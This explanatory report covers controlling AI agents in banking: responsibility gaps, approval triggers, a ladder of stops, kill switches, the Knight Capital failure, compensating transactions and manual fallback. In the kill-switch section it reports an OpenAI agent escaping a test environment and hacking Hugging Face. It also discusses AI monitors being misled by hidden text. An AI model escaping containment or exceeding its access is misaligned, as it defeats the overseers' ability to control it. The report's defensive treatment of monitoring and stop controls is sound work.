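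A single final decision-maker is therefore not enough to make responsibility clear. If the bank's loan officer can only veto loans that the credit agent has approved, the officer shares responsibility for bad loans, and nobody is responsible when the agent refuses a good customer. If the officer can also approve loans the agent rejected, and the agents only advise, the officer alone is responsible for every outcome. Naumov and Tao's work on responsibility gaps shows that, when everyone knows what has already happened, a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

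But this clarity would leave a bank much more exposed to fraud. An officer who can send out money regardless of what the agents find could send it to a friend, and banks separate duties to prevent that. For payments, it is better to keep two independent approvals and accept that responsibility is diffused, provided the bank records what each approver was supposed to check. For refused loans, the bank could close the responsibility gap by giving one person the power to reconsider and approve them.

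The proof on diffusion also assumes that participants act in turn and know every earlier action. A real officer may never see the blank field. In their work on gaps, Naumov and Tao discuss a person drawing straws who could have picked the right one but had no way of knowing which it was. They argue that in such cases a person should count as responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. With incomplete information, the exact match between procedures without gaps and elected dictatorships no longer holds.

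Checking a large procedure can be very hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient general method can detect either problem, and that checking for gaps is the harder task. The difficulty matters little for a small group of agents. Five agents that can each say yes or no produce 32 combinations, which the bank can list in a table, but thirty produce more than a billion.

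### Agents that follow the rules and still discriminate

Some failures appear only in the overall pattern of decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation of one. The work was done at Santander's AI laboratory, which also ran the experiment on rules in prompts and code. The simulation had 200 credit components, which were simple formulas and not language models, and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had "thin files", meaning short or sparse credit histories, so the components' estimates for them were less certain, with an uncertainty of 0.65 compared with 0.30 for the other group.

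Each component lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty. Apart from some random noise, the formula was:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have an estimate of 0.70 and the cut-off is 0.50. With a caution of 0.3, the applicant with a full file scores 0.61 and the one with a thin file scores 0.505, so both get a loan. If the caution rises to 0.6, their scores fall to 0.52 and 0.31, and only the applicant with the full file gets a loan.

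The researchers checked whether each component treated applicants with the same cautious score equally, and every component passed every time. But all of them adjusted their caution in response to the same signal about losses in the loan portfolio, and over 400 steps the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The researchers had set a limit of 5 points for the simulation, but this limit is not a legal threshold.

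They then added a monitor for the difference between the groups. Whenever the difference exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess. This held the difference at 5.2 points.

The simulation shows that the overall result can be unacceptable even when each agent passes a check, but this finding depends heavily on which check is used. A single component using this formula would also disadvantage people with thin files, and comparing its approval rates for the two groups would reveal the problem. The simulation therefore mainly shows the weakness of a poor fairness test, not an effect of how agents interact. A joint check is essential when no single agent handles enough people from both groups to make that comparison, for example if each agent serves a different region.

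The simulation was also largely set up so that the difference would grow, because caution was almost always adjusted upward. The monitor had the exact approval figures and could act on them at once. A real bank would face delays and have incomplete data about its applicants, and its corrections might lead to more losses or unnecessary refusals. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect won't carry over to real lending.

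Unequal results are one of six kinds of collective failure they describe. Agents can also change their behaviour in response to one another, react in the same way to a common signal, or pass on sensitive information through a shared memory. They can combine permitted actions to do something nobody allowed. For example, if one agent may change a customer's phone number and another may send a security code to the number on file, together they can send the code to a thief. The last kind is a joint result that nobody can explain or answer for.

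### The proposed controls for a group of agents

The researchers propose an arrangement called ARIA to control the group as a whole. It has six parts, shown here as the invented bank might use them:

| Part | What the bank would do | Record it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Set lending and fairness rules for each country | Versions of the rules, exceptions and changes |
| Group monitoring | Compare the agents' combined decisions with the expected pattern | Results over time and a map of how agents depend on one another |
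| Limited authority | Define what each agent may do without asking | Permissions, escalations and changes in authority |
| Intervention | Reduce an agent's authority after a warning | Each intervention and its reversal |
| Learning from incidents | Test new rules on old cases | Test results and withdrawn changes |
| Human competence | Have loan officers regularly assess cases themselves | Practice results and recertification |

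The smallest version a bank could start with includes a register of agents, a table of their permissions, a map of the models, data and tools they share, and monitoring of group results. The map would be particularly useful after the bakery's loss, because it would show which other agents read the same blank field.

For group monitoring, the researchers suggest a number called M₂, which compares the agents' actual decisions with an expected distribution:

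M₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and ln 2 is its largest possible value. M₂ is 1 if the distributions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the bank expects its agents to approve 60% of applications, refuse 30% and refer 10% to staff, but they actually approve 75%, refuse 15% and refer 10%. M₂ is then about 0.976. This is still close to 1 even though the agents refuse half as many applications as expected, so the bank would have to set its alarm threshold very carefully.

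In a second simulation, M₂ gave a warning a median of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the agents to change their permitted actions for 70 steps before increasing the prohibited ones, which gave M₂ a large head start. M₂ also can't detect harm that leaves the totals unchanged. For example, if the agents approve more bakeries and fewer ice-cream sellers, overall approvals may stay at 60%.

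ARIA is still a research proposal, and the researchers say their paper is not evidence that Santander uses it. They suggest five stages of field trials. They warn that a bank has an incentive to find that its own controls work, so they want hypotheses registered in advance, outside academics who are free to publish any result, and access to the raw records for regulators.

They also argue that because checking for responsibility gaps is generally so hard, verification can't replace monitoring and intervention. The mathematics doesn't prove this for a particular bank, whose procedure may be small enough to check completely. A better reason to monitor the agents is that a perfectly clear approval procedure can still produce discriminatory loans.

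### Whether responsibility belongs to the whole system

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that developers can't make a group of agents responsible by making each agent behave well. They define responsibility as the system's ability to stay in agreement with human values while it pursues its goals, with measurements that people can verify and trace.

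They argue that agents may interpret the same instruction differently, so two well-behaved agents can act on incompatible readings. One agent may invent a fact that others accept, and each repetition then makes it look better supported. The result can also depend on which agent speaks first, even if nothing else changes. Testing agents individually doesn't reveal these problems, and adding more capable agents has sometimes made a group perform worse.

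Hu and colleagues also reviewed ten areas of use, including software development and financial trading. They judged that none of the examples dealt fully with agreement between agents, uncertainty, security and oversight. The trading system only partly addressed agreement and did not address the other three. They recommend measuring how well the whole group agrees, and having software supervise routine work while people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

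The practical part of the argument is convincing, and the blank field in the bakery's file illustrates it. But once the bank understands that failure, it can give one agent a rule to prevent it, such as "never treat a blank as zero". Many failures of the whole system therefore lead to better duties for individual agents. Cases like the difference in approval rates are harder, because a rule for a single decision may not be enough.

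Agreement is also a doubtful goal for agents that check each other's work. If the fraud agent accepts the credit agent's mistake, the two agree and the bank loses money. Hu and colleagues treat conflict as a normal feature that systems must manage, but they don't provide a tested measure that rewards justified disagreement, which a bank would need.

A system can behave responsibly in their sense, but neither it nor any single agent can answer for a loss. If a bank held the system as a whole responsible, each manager could deflect blame by pointing to an agent that had passed its tests. The bank can prevent this by making one executive answerable for the system's results, including approval rates for different types of customer, and giving that person the authority to change any of the agents.

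## Human approval, stop triggers and kill switches

The executive who answers for the lending agents can change any of them, but this authority is of little use if the bank notices a fault too late. Monitoring has to detect the problem, a rule or a person has to decide what to do, and a control has to take effect. Delay at any step lets more bad loans or payments through. For some actions, the bank can avoid relying on a quick response by requiring a person's approval before the agent acts.

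### Actions that wait for a person

The risk-based triggers for human approval in the FSB's final text could start with payment size. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the June draft recommended human approval or dual authorisation (agreement by two parties before the money moves) for agents' financial transactions above a threshold value, especially those involving customers' funds.

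The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls and direct human oversight could increase with the consequences of an agent's failure, even when the technology is simple. A rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The invented bank's payment agent therefore needs closer attention than its document agent, even if both run on the same model.

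The bank might require a loan officer's approval in these cases:

- The loan, or the customer's total borrowing over the past 30 days, exceeds £25,000.
- The receiving account has changed since the fraud check.
- The credit agent and the checking agent disagree.
- A figure that the decision depends on is missing.

Without the 30-day total, the agents could grant one customer two £20,000 loans with no human review. The tool gateway should apply these triggers itself, because a prompt that tells an agent to ask when it is unsure does not help when the agent makes a mistake without showing doubt, as the credit agent did with the blank debt field.

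The threshold must also suit the number of reviewers. If 40 loans a day exceed £25,000, one loan officer who reviews 40 a day can cover them. If the bank lowers the threshold to £10,000 and 160 loans a day exceed it, the bank needs four officers.

Approvals can become a formality even when there are enough officers. According to DIGIT, the FSB identifies workforce deskilling as a risk. An officer who has approved 2,000 sound loans in a row may stop reading the accounts. The bank can measure this by occasionally planting a file with a known fault. If officers catch 19 of 20 planted faults in the first month and 11 of 20 in the sixth, their review has become much weaker.

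### Why people cannot watch every step

The FSB's June draft accepted that people cannot monitor every agent in real time, and that monitoring becomes less practical as firms use more agents. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If the lending agents take 200 steps per loan, 400 loans a day would involve 80,000 steps. Checking each step for ten seconds would take 222 hours, or a full working day for 28 people.

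Longer tasks will make this harder. The Asian Banker reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has spoken about plans for agents in 2026 that can run for hours on their own. But he also said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

The draft described six models of human oversight. In the most hands-on model, a person approves every output. For agents, the FSB pointed instead to "human-in-command", in which people set the boundaries and guardrails but do not approve individual decisions. It also expected firms to need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring as the number of agents grows, where an AI system alerts people when an agent misses its performance targets or drifts outside its defined limits.

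Some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, according to a toolkit the organization completed in May 2026.

An AI monitor may miss the same problems as the agents it watches or be misled by the same hidden text. The bank can reduce this risk by having ordinary code count payments and refused requests and add up the amounts. The AI monitor can then look for things that are hard to count, such as an agent giving a strange reason for opening a file. It should be able to raise an alarm or lower a limit, but never to raise a limit or approve a payment.

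Another solution is to require human approval at a stage where there is less to approve. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, cards, online payments and digital banking. Even at one second per signal, checking them all by hand would take about 2,800 people working eight-hour shifts. Instead, the bank has an agent propose new fraud detection rules, and its fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it goes live.

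The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. This comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because changes in criminals' and customers' behaviour also affect losses.

DCITS, the Chinese supplier that argues for a shared runtime, proposed a similar approach in its reply to the FSB. It would reserve human approval for rare outputs that have a large effect, such as detection rules. This uses people's time well, because one rule can affect millions of payments. But the analysts need evidence of what the rule will do. A rule that wrongly blocks 0.1% of payments would stop 1,000 honest ones in every million. An analyst could easily miss this by reading the rule alone, but a trial on past payments would reveal it.

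The invented bank could similarly have a person approve every change to the credit agent's instructions or cut-off score. A person would still need to review large or unusual loans, where the facts of each case matter. In China, this human-in-command approach would not be enough where the NFRA's rule on hard-to-explain AI requires a person to make the final decision.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

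The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* require institutions to monitor AI in use and to set up human supervision and intervention at the key points of high-risk applications. Institutions must also set their own conditions for emergency deactivation and for a model's exit.

Emergency deactivation and exit need different conditions because deactivation responds to immediate danger, while exit responds to a model that is no longer good enough. The invented bank could stop the payment agent at once if it requests a second payment for the same loan or repeatedly tries to use a forbidden tool. It could decide to withdraw the credit agent's model if more than 3% of the agent's decisions are wrong in each of two consecutive monthly samples, or if the supplier stops maintaining the model. The bank would then have time to prepare a replacement.

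The NFRA also names dangers specific to agents: data leaks, contaminated memory, agents that exceed their identity's authority, misuse of tools and loss of control during operation. The bank can turn several of these into measurable triggers. If the document agent usually opens 30 customer files an hour and suddenly opens 3,000, the bank can block further access without first finding out why.

If the bank writes down its trigger conditions beforehand, the person on duty during an incident can act without first having to prove that the fault is real or persuade the sales department to accept lost business. The bank should also treat the loss of monitoring as a trigger. If the monitor has sent no results for two minutes, the gateway can lower the payment limits until someone finds out why.

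Some decisions still need human judgement. A sudden rise in refused loans might mean the credit agent is faulty, or that a large local employer has closed and many applicants have lost income. Code can detect the rise and limit the damage, but a person who knows the business is better placed to decide whether to stop lending.

### A ladder of stops

A single switch for everything would make people reluctant to use it. The bank can instead use a series of stops of increasing severity, with a clear rule about who may use each one:

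| Stop | Effect in the lending example | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut limits | The largest payment falls from £50,000 to £5,000 and the daily total from £200,000 to £20,000 | The gateway automatically, or any operator on duty |
| Read-only | Agents can read files and draft results but can't change records or request payments | The gateway automatically, or any operator on duty |
| Pause one agent | The agent gets no new work, and the gateway refuses its requests | The operator on duty or the agent's owner |
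| Pause the workflow | The orchestrator and all four agents stop | The head of lending operations, or the operator if the head does not answer within two minutes |
| Revoke all credentials | Every system rejects the agents and their sub-agents | The head of security or the accountable executive |

The bank can go straight to the measure that fits the problem. If an intruder has taken over several agents, it should revoke all credentials immediately. If the credit agent has only become slow, lower limits or a pause may be enough. Revocation is more disruptive because staff have to issue new credentials and reconnect each agent before lending can resume.

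The lower steps also fit the FSB draft's advice on access. The draft recommended systems that grant, change or revoke an agent's permissions in real time, based on its behaviour and circumstances, rather than the fixed profiles firms use for staff. DBS, a Singaporean bank, has begun to build a central layer for managing agents, called a "control plane", into work such as preparing credit memos.

No stop should depend on the agent's cooperation. The gateway refuses the agent's requests and the payment system rejects its credentials, whatever the agent does next. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune. This incident gives the bank good reason to keep the controls for stopping an agent in systems that the agent cannot change.

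Operators also need to know that they won't be reprimanded for a pause that proves unnecessary. Otherwise they will wait for more evidence, and the delay may cost more than the pause. The bank should therefore let junior staff impose the less severe stops, but require more authority to lift them.

### What happens to the agents that are waiting

Pausing one agent can affect the whole group. Suppose the bank pauses the fraud agent. The document agent continues to prepare files and the credit agent continues to assess them, but the payment agent is idle because the gateway refuses any payment without a fraud clearance. Finished credit decisions build up, awaiting fraud checks.

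If 30 applications arrive each hour, pausing the fraud agent for two hours leaves 60 waiting. When it resumes, the agent can check 40 applications an hour, but 30 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour. Clearing it takes six hours, which brings the total disruption to lending to eight hours. The bank could shorten this by setting the orchestrator to accept fewer applications during the pause.

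The orchestrator also has to receive a "paused" status when the fraud agent is paused, so that it holds the waiting files and stops sending requests. Without that status, it may resend each request when it gets no answer. With 60 files waiting and one retry a minute for each, it would send 3,600 messages an hour, and the fraud agent might check the same file many times when it resumes.

A missing response must never count as approval. If the payment agent is programmed to proceed when a fraud check takes longer than ten minutes, pausing the fraud agent to protect the bank would let payments through without a fraud check. The gateway prevents this by requiring two separate approvals, but a bank without that rule would need to pause the payment agent along with the fraud agent.

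A sub-agent can also keep running after its parent agent is paused, for example when the document agent has started a helper to read a long set of accounts. The gateway should therefore apply each stop to every sub-agent that received its permissions from the paused agent. A payment already on its way needs separate treatment, because blocking further requests does not recall it.

Pausing the whole workflow avoids some of these problems but causes a larger interruption. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a kill switch could disrupt day-to-day operations and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. Before the bank pauses lending, it should know how many customers will be waiting and who will contact them.

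### How much money gets out before the stop

The bank can estimate the value at risk with a simple formula:

exposure = value per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Take an invented payments company in the US. Its payment agent normally sends two payments a minute of $5,000 each. A fault makes it send 20 a minute, so $100,000 leaves every minute. Monitoring takes seven minutes to detect the fault, the manager takes four to decide, and the stop takes one to work:

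$100,000 × (7 + 4 + 1) = $1.2 million

Halving the time the switch takes to act would save only $50,000, whereas an automatic rule that removed the four-minute decision would save $400,000. The company should measure all three times in drills, including at night, when the manager may need 15 minutes to answer the phone.

A spending cap works even if nobody notices the fault. Suppose the gateway allows no more than $250,000 in any ten minutes. Normal business uses $100,000 of this, but the faulty agent reaches the cap after 2.5 minutes if the count starts at zero. The cap keeps $950,000 from leaving. The gateway should then stay closed until a person has looked at the payments, because reopening it automatically could let out another $250,000 every ten minutes.

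The company has to set the cap to suit its normal business. If it ordinarily sent 20 payments a minute, the same cap would stop legitimate payments after 2.5 minutes. A cap on payments to new recipients might then work better, since payments to existing recipients could continue while the gateway blocked a sudden flow of money to unfamiliar accounts.

The loss may be smaller than the exposure, because some of the payments may be correct and the company may recover others. The formula also assumes a steady flow of payments, but an attacker might start with the largest. AI-enabled attacks may leave less time to respond, which the DFSA paper describes as a narrowing response window.

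When lending agents make bad credit decisions, nearly all the delay in stopping them comes from detecting the fault. Suppose the agents make two unaffordable loans of £40,000 every working day, and the bank notices only after 60 working days, when borrowers begin to miss repayments. By then it has lent £4.8 million to people who probably can't repay it. Every loan was within the limits, so no cap would have blocked it, and a kill switch that works in one second would have saved almost nothing. If loan officers checked a sample each week and found the fault after five working days, the bank would have lent £400,000 in such loans.

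### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading firms faced the same problem long before banks used AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how in an October 2013 order.

Knight Capital's staff had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but missed the eighth. On that server, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

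Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Once staff saw the problem, they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked properly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function there too. Stopping all orders first would have given them time to find the cause safely.

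Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which many of the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have reduced it to about $51 million.

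The Knight case is useful here because each part of the stopping sequence failed on its own: the people who received the warning did not read it, the firm chose to keep repairing the software, and the limit was not connected to anything that could enforce it. Knight's software followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence of how AI agents reason.

### Rules for stopping automated trading

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Knight was its first enforcement case under the rule. The firm paid $12 million to settle. The rule requires brokers with access to a trading venue to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because the controls must block an order before it reaches the market, the rule's main protection is closer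 to the spending cap than to a kill switch, which the rule does not explicitly require.

Since January 2018, a regulation under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all connected venues. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the others.

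The regulation also requires automatic alerts to appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A firm therefore can't leave the decision entirely to traders, who may want to keep trading.

The American and European rules are both still in force. The EU rule covers trading in which a computer determines details of an order with little or no human intervention, so it would apply to an AI agent that places its own orders. Neither rule covers the invented bank's lending agents. Both rules also work within one firm, while exchanges and regulators are responsible for halting a whole market.

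Even in trading, the kill functionality can cancel orders that nobody has yet accepted, but it can't undo completed trades. At Knight, it would have prevented further trades without reversing the millions of trades already made. Payment agents face a similar limit, because the bank can cancel an instruction still waiting in the gateway much more easily than it can retrieve money from another bank.

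### False alarms and late stops

Knight stopped too late, but a firm that stops at every alarm can also lose a lot of money. The right response depends on how likely the fault is to be real, what a needless stop costs and how much a justified stop saves. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* > cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + saving from a justified stop)

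Without a spending cap, the payments company in the earlier example would lose $1.2 million to the fault. A monitor that checks the flow every minute can detect the fault after two minutes, when $200,000 has gone. An immediate pause would then save the remaining $1 million. A needless pause costs $20,000 in staff time and compensation for late payments. The company should therefore pause if the chance of a real fault is above $20,000 / $1,020,000, or about 2%.

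Pausing at every alarm can cost the company more than it saves. The monitor makes 1,440 checks a day, and if one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the company gets 144 false alarms in 100 days. If one real fault occurs in that time, only 1 in 145 alarms, or about 0.7%, would be genuine. At these rates, pausing every time would cost $2.88 million to save $1 million.

A milder stop changes the result. Suppose the gateway responds to an alarm by limiting payments to the normal two a minute. A faulty agent could then send only $100,000 over the remaining ten minutes, so the limit would save $900,000. If each of the 144 false alarms costs $1,000, the total cost is $144,000. The company comes out $756,000 ahead, even though almost every alarm is false.

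It can then wait for better evidence before pausing all payments. If false alarms occurred independently, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce needless pauses to an average of about one every 694 days. They probably don't, because a busy payday can set off the same alarm for an hour. A second alarm is more informative if it measures something else, such as duplicate payments or money going to accounts opened that morning.

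The company should send staff only the alarms that need a decision and let the gateway handle the rest. Someone who receives 145 messages for every real fault may soon stop acting on them, much as Knight's staff did not act on the 97 emails.

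## Unfinished transactions, manual fallback and restart

Stopping the agents limits the damage a faulty one can do, but it can also cause harm if it interrupts them halfway through their work. Suppose the bank has approved the bakery's £40,000 loan, and the baker has paid a deposit on an oven, with the balance due on delivery on Friday. On Wednesday the bank pauses its lending agents because of a fault in another customer's file. The bakery's loan is sound, but the baker may lose the oven and the deposit.

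### What a stop can leave half-finished

If the stop cuts the connection after the gateway sends a payment instruction but before the receipt comes back, the bank doesn't know whether the bakery has received the loan. Sending the instruction again could pay the bakery twice, but doing nothing could leave it without the loan.

Stopping trading agents partway through a transaction can leave a firm exposed to the market. Suppose one agent buys £10 million of shares and a second sells futures contracts to offset a fall in their price. If the stop comes after the purchase but before the futures sale, a 2% fall in the shares costs the firm £200,000. The firm should give a trader or a simple program the authority to complete the hedge or sell the shares after a stop.

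Half-finished transactions were a problem for banks long before AI. In June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt after other banks had paid it Deutsche marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. Since 2002, the settlement system CLS has avoided this problem for many currency trades by completing both payments or neither. The invented bank can similarly ensure that either all the steps in its own database are completed or none are, but it can't do this when a step takes place at another company.

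### Recording each step and repeating it safely

To find out how far each file has got, staff need a durable record, which survives even if the agents lose their working memory. For the bakery's payment, the gateway would proceed like this:

1. It records that it is about to request £40,000 for loan 1047.
2. It sends the request.
3. It records the payment system's answer and the receipt number.

If the first entry exists but the last one doesn't, staff know they must check the payment system to find out what happened. A gateway that wrote only the last entry would leave no record of a payment whose receipt went missing.

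In a fixed workflow, a loan file's current stage usually shows which steps are complete. An agent may have chosen its own steps, so the record must include everything it did that affected someone else, such as emailing the applicant for a tax return. Otherwise, the loan officer who takes over may ask for the return again, or wait for one that nobody requested.

The gateway already blocks duplicate requests for the same loan, but after a stop the bank may have to repeat a request deliberately without paying twice. Programmers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. To make a payment request idempotent, the gateway attaches a unique key to it, such as "loan 1047, payout". The payment system stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

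Idempotency keys don't prevent duplicate payments if an agent creates a new key for each attempt, so the gateway should build the key from the loan number. Some payment services also delete keys after as little as 24 hours, so after a three-day stop the bank should check a payment's status before repeating the request.

### Compensating for completed steps

A compensating transaction is a new step that offsets one the bank has already completed. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the method in 1987 for long transactions, which they called sagas. If a saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

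T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T₁ is the first step and C₁ is the step that offsets it. In the lending example, some steps are much easier to offset than others:

| Completed step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve £40,000 for the loan | Release the reservation | Nothing |
| Register a claim on the bakery's equipment | Register its release | Both entries on the public record |
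| Email the approval | Send a correction and phone the baker | An oven the baker has already ordered |
| Pay out the loan | Ask for the money back | A debt, if the baker has spent it |

The bank should therefore make the payment last, after every check that could still stop the loan. Each compensating step also needs its own record and key, or the bank could release the same reservation twice. Staff or an ordinary program should carry out these steps. The agents may have lost their credentials during the stop, and the bank shouldn't rely on a faulty agent to repair its own mistakes.

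Compensation can't be relied on once a payment is final, meaning that the sender can no longer withdraw it. In the UK, a bank can't cancel a transfer that has gone through Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers. The bank can ask the receiving bank for help, but if the recipient disputes the claim or has spent the money, recovering it may require going to court.

Recovering a mistaken payment can take years. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. A court ruled for them in February 2021, and Citibank won on appeal in September 2022.

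Agents can cause the same problem faster and in more places. The FSB's June draft warns that an agent's unauthorized actions may be difficult or impossible to override or remedy. A firm can offset a completed trade only at the current market price, and it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's file once a stranger has read it.

### A stop that catches 300 files

Suppose the bank discovers at 11 o'clock on Wednesday that the credit agent has been treating blank debt fields as zero. The head of lending operations pauses the whole workflow, which has 300 files in progress. In the loan ledger, 180 are undecided, 90 are approved but not paid out, and 30 are paid out.

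Before anyone acts on these numbers, staff need to reconcile them by comparing independent records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. The ledger shows 30 payments totalling £1,050,000, while the payment system shows 32 totalling £1,120,000. The £70,000 difference comes from two payments that went out just before the stop and whose receipts never reached the ledger. There are therefore 32 paid files and 88 that are approved but unpaid.

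Without this comparison, staff might pay the two customers again. The gateway would reject a second payment with the same key, but staff using a separate payment screen may bypass that check. Manual payments should therefore use the same keys.

| Files | What the bank does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 180 undecided | Assesses them by hand, the most urgent first | Loan officers decide each loan; the head of lending operations sets the order |
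| 88 approved but unpaid | Holds the money and rechecks each decision | A loan officer confirms or withdraws the approval; a second person releases any payment |
| 32 paid | Checks the account, the amount and whether the customer can repay | Payments staff start recoveries; the executive for lending approves changes to loan terms |

The bank reviews the paid files first, because money sent to the wrong account may soon be gone. Suppose all 32 payments went to the right accounts, but four customers have debts that the credit agent missed. They applied in good faith and may have spent the money, so demanding it back at once could ruin them. The executive might instead let a customer repay £40,000 over eight years rather than five, which cuts the monthly payment from £667 to £417 before interest but increases the bank's risk of loss.

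Of the 88 customers with approved files, 28 have already signed a loan agreement, including the baker. The bank may have a legal duty to lend to them, so its lawyers need to look at any file that fails the recheck. If each recheck takes 20 minutes, two officers can finish all 28 in under five hours. The bakery's file passes, two people approve the payment by hand, and the money reaches the oven seller on Thursday. The bank can more easily withdraw the other 60 approvals, although some of those customers may also have made plans based on them.

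The 180 undecided files need no compensating payments, but they account for most of the work. Officers can use the document agent's figures if they check every blank against the original papers. At 45 minutes per file, this takes 135 hours, or almost four days for six officers with six productive hours a day, even if the bank accepts no new applications. The bank should tell these customers how long they will wait, so that those in a hurry can apply elsewhere.

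### Whether enough people can take over

An insurer in the FSB's June draft shows how much work a manual fallback might have to handle. Its underwriters, who assess risks and set the terms of insurance, receive about 4,000 emailed requests for a preliminary assessment each month. They used to answer simple requests in one business day and complex ones in two to three. AI now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and an underwriter reviews it.

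The old times include waiting in a queue. If every request had really taken eight hours of work, the insurer would have needed about 267 people. The FSB doesn't give the working time, so suppose that 70% of requests take 30 minutes and the rest take 90, which averages 48 minutes. If an underwriter has six productive hours on each of 20 days a month, or 120 hours, the calculation is:

staff needed = requests per month × minutes per request / (60 × 120)

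4,000 × 48 / 7,200 ≈ 26.7

The insurer would need 27 people for a full manual fallback. The answer depends heavily on the assumed time:

| Work per request | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (reviewing an AI draft) | 6 |
| 24 minutes | 14 |
| 48 minutes | 27 |
| 72 minutes | 40 |
| 96 minutes | 54 |

If the insurer had kept only the six people it needs to review drafts, one week without AI would create a backlog that took almost ten weeks to clear. About 1,000 requests would arrive that week, and the six could complete 225 by hand, leaving 775 waiting. When the AI returned, they could review 1,080 drafts a week, only 80 more than arrive. Six extra reviewers would cut the time needed to clear the backlog to less than a week.

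A firm may also take on more work once it has AI, and a manual fallback based on its old staffing would then be too small. The FSB draft describes a large bank whose AI platform halved the time relationship managers needed to prepare for clients and allowed about three times as much client dialogue. If preparation grows in line with dialogue, keeping up that contact by hand would take about three times as many preparation hours as before the platform.

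Several manual fallbacks could also need the same staff at the same time. The insurer's company-wide review of manual work eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025. If they represent a year's work and each took 20 minutes, doing them by hand would require about 93 full-time staff. A failure in one department would bring back only a fraction of this work, but if a model shared by all departments failed, the work could return in every department at once.

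### Skills and systems for manual work

Staff also have to remember how to do the work. If lack of practice raises the time per request from 48 to 72 minutes, the insurer needs 40 people instead of 27. Each of the six reviewers could keep in practice by completing two requests a week without AI. This would take them 9.6 hours a week in total, about 5% of their working time. They should do some complex cases too, because those are harder to relearn during an emergency.

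How quickly staff lose their skills probably depends on what work the AI leaves to them. The FSB draft describes a medium-sized bank that uses AI to prepare loan proposals for small businesses, cutting the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The AI extracts financial data with over 80% accuracy, so staff who correct its errors still get regular practice at reading accounts. As accuracy improves, they will get less practice from this work, and the bank will have to arrange other practice for them.

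Even skilled staff can't take over if they depend on the system that has failed. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, failures disrupted its branches and telephone service as well as online banking, and normal service didn't return until December. The invented bank's officers therefore need a way to open files and make payments if the agents' platform is unavailable. They also need permissions that are already active when the platform fails, which the bank may have removed as unnecessary while the agents did the job.

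A backup system can take over faster than people, but it should not share the original fault. If the bank switches the credit agent to another supplier's model but keeps the same instructions, the new model may treat blanks as zero too. A simpler program that accepts only complete files and sends the rest to loan officers would handle fewer loans but avoid this mistake.

### What regulators expect of continuity plans

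Article 26 of the NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* requires institutions to include AI applications in their business continuity management. They must analyse how a failure would affect the business, prepare emergency plans, and strengthen incident handling and disaster recovery. When a failure occurs, staff must step in promptly or the institution must activate a backup system.

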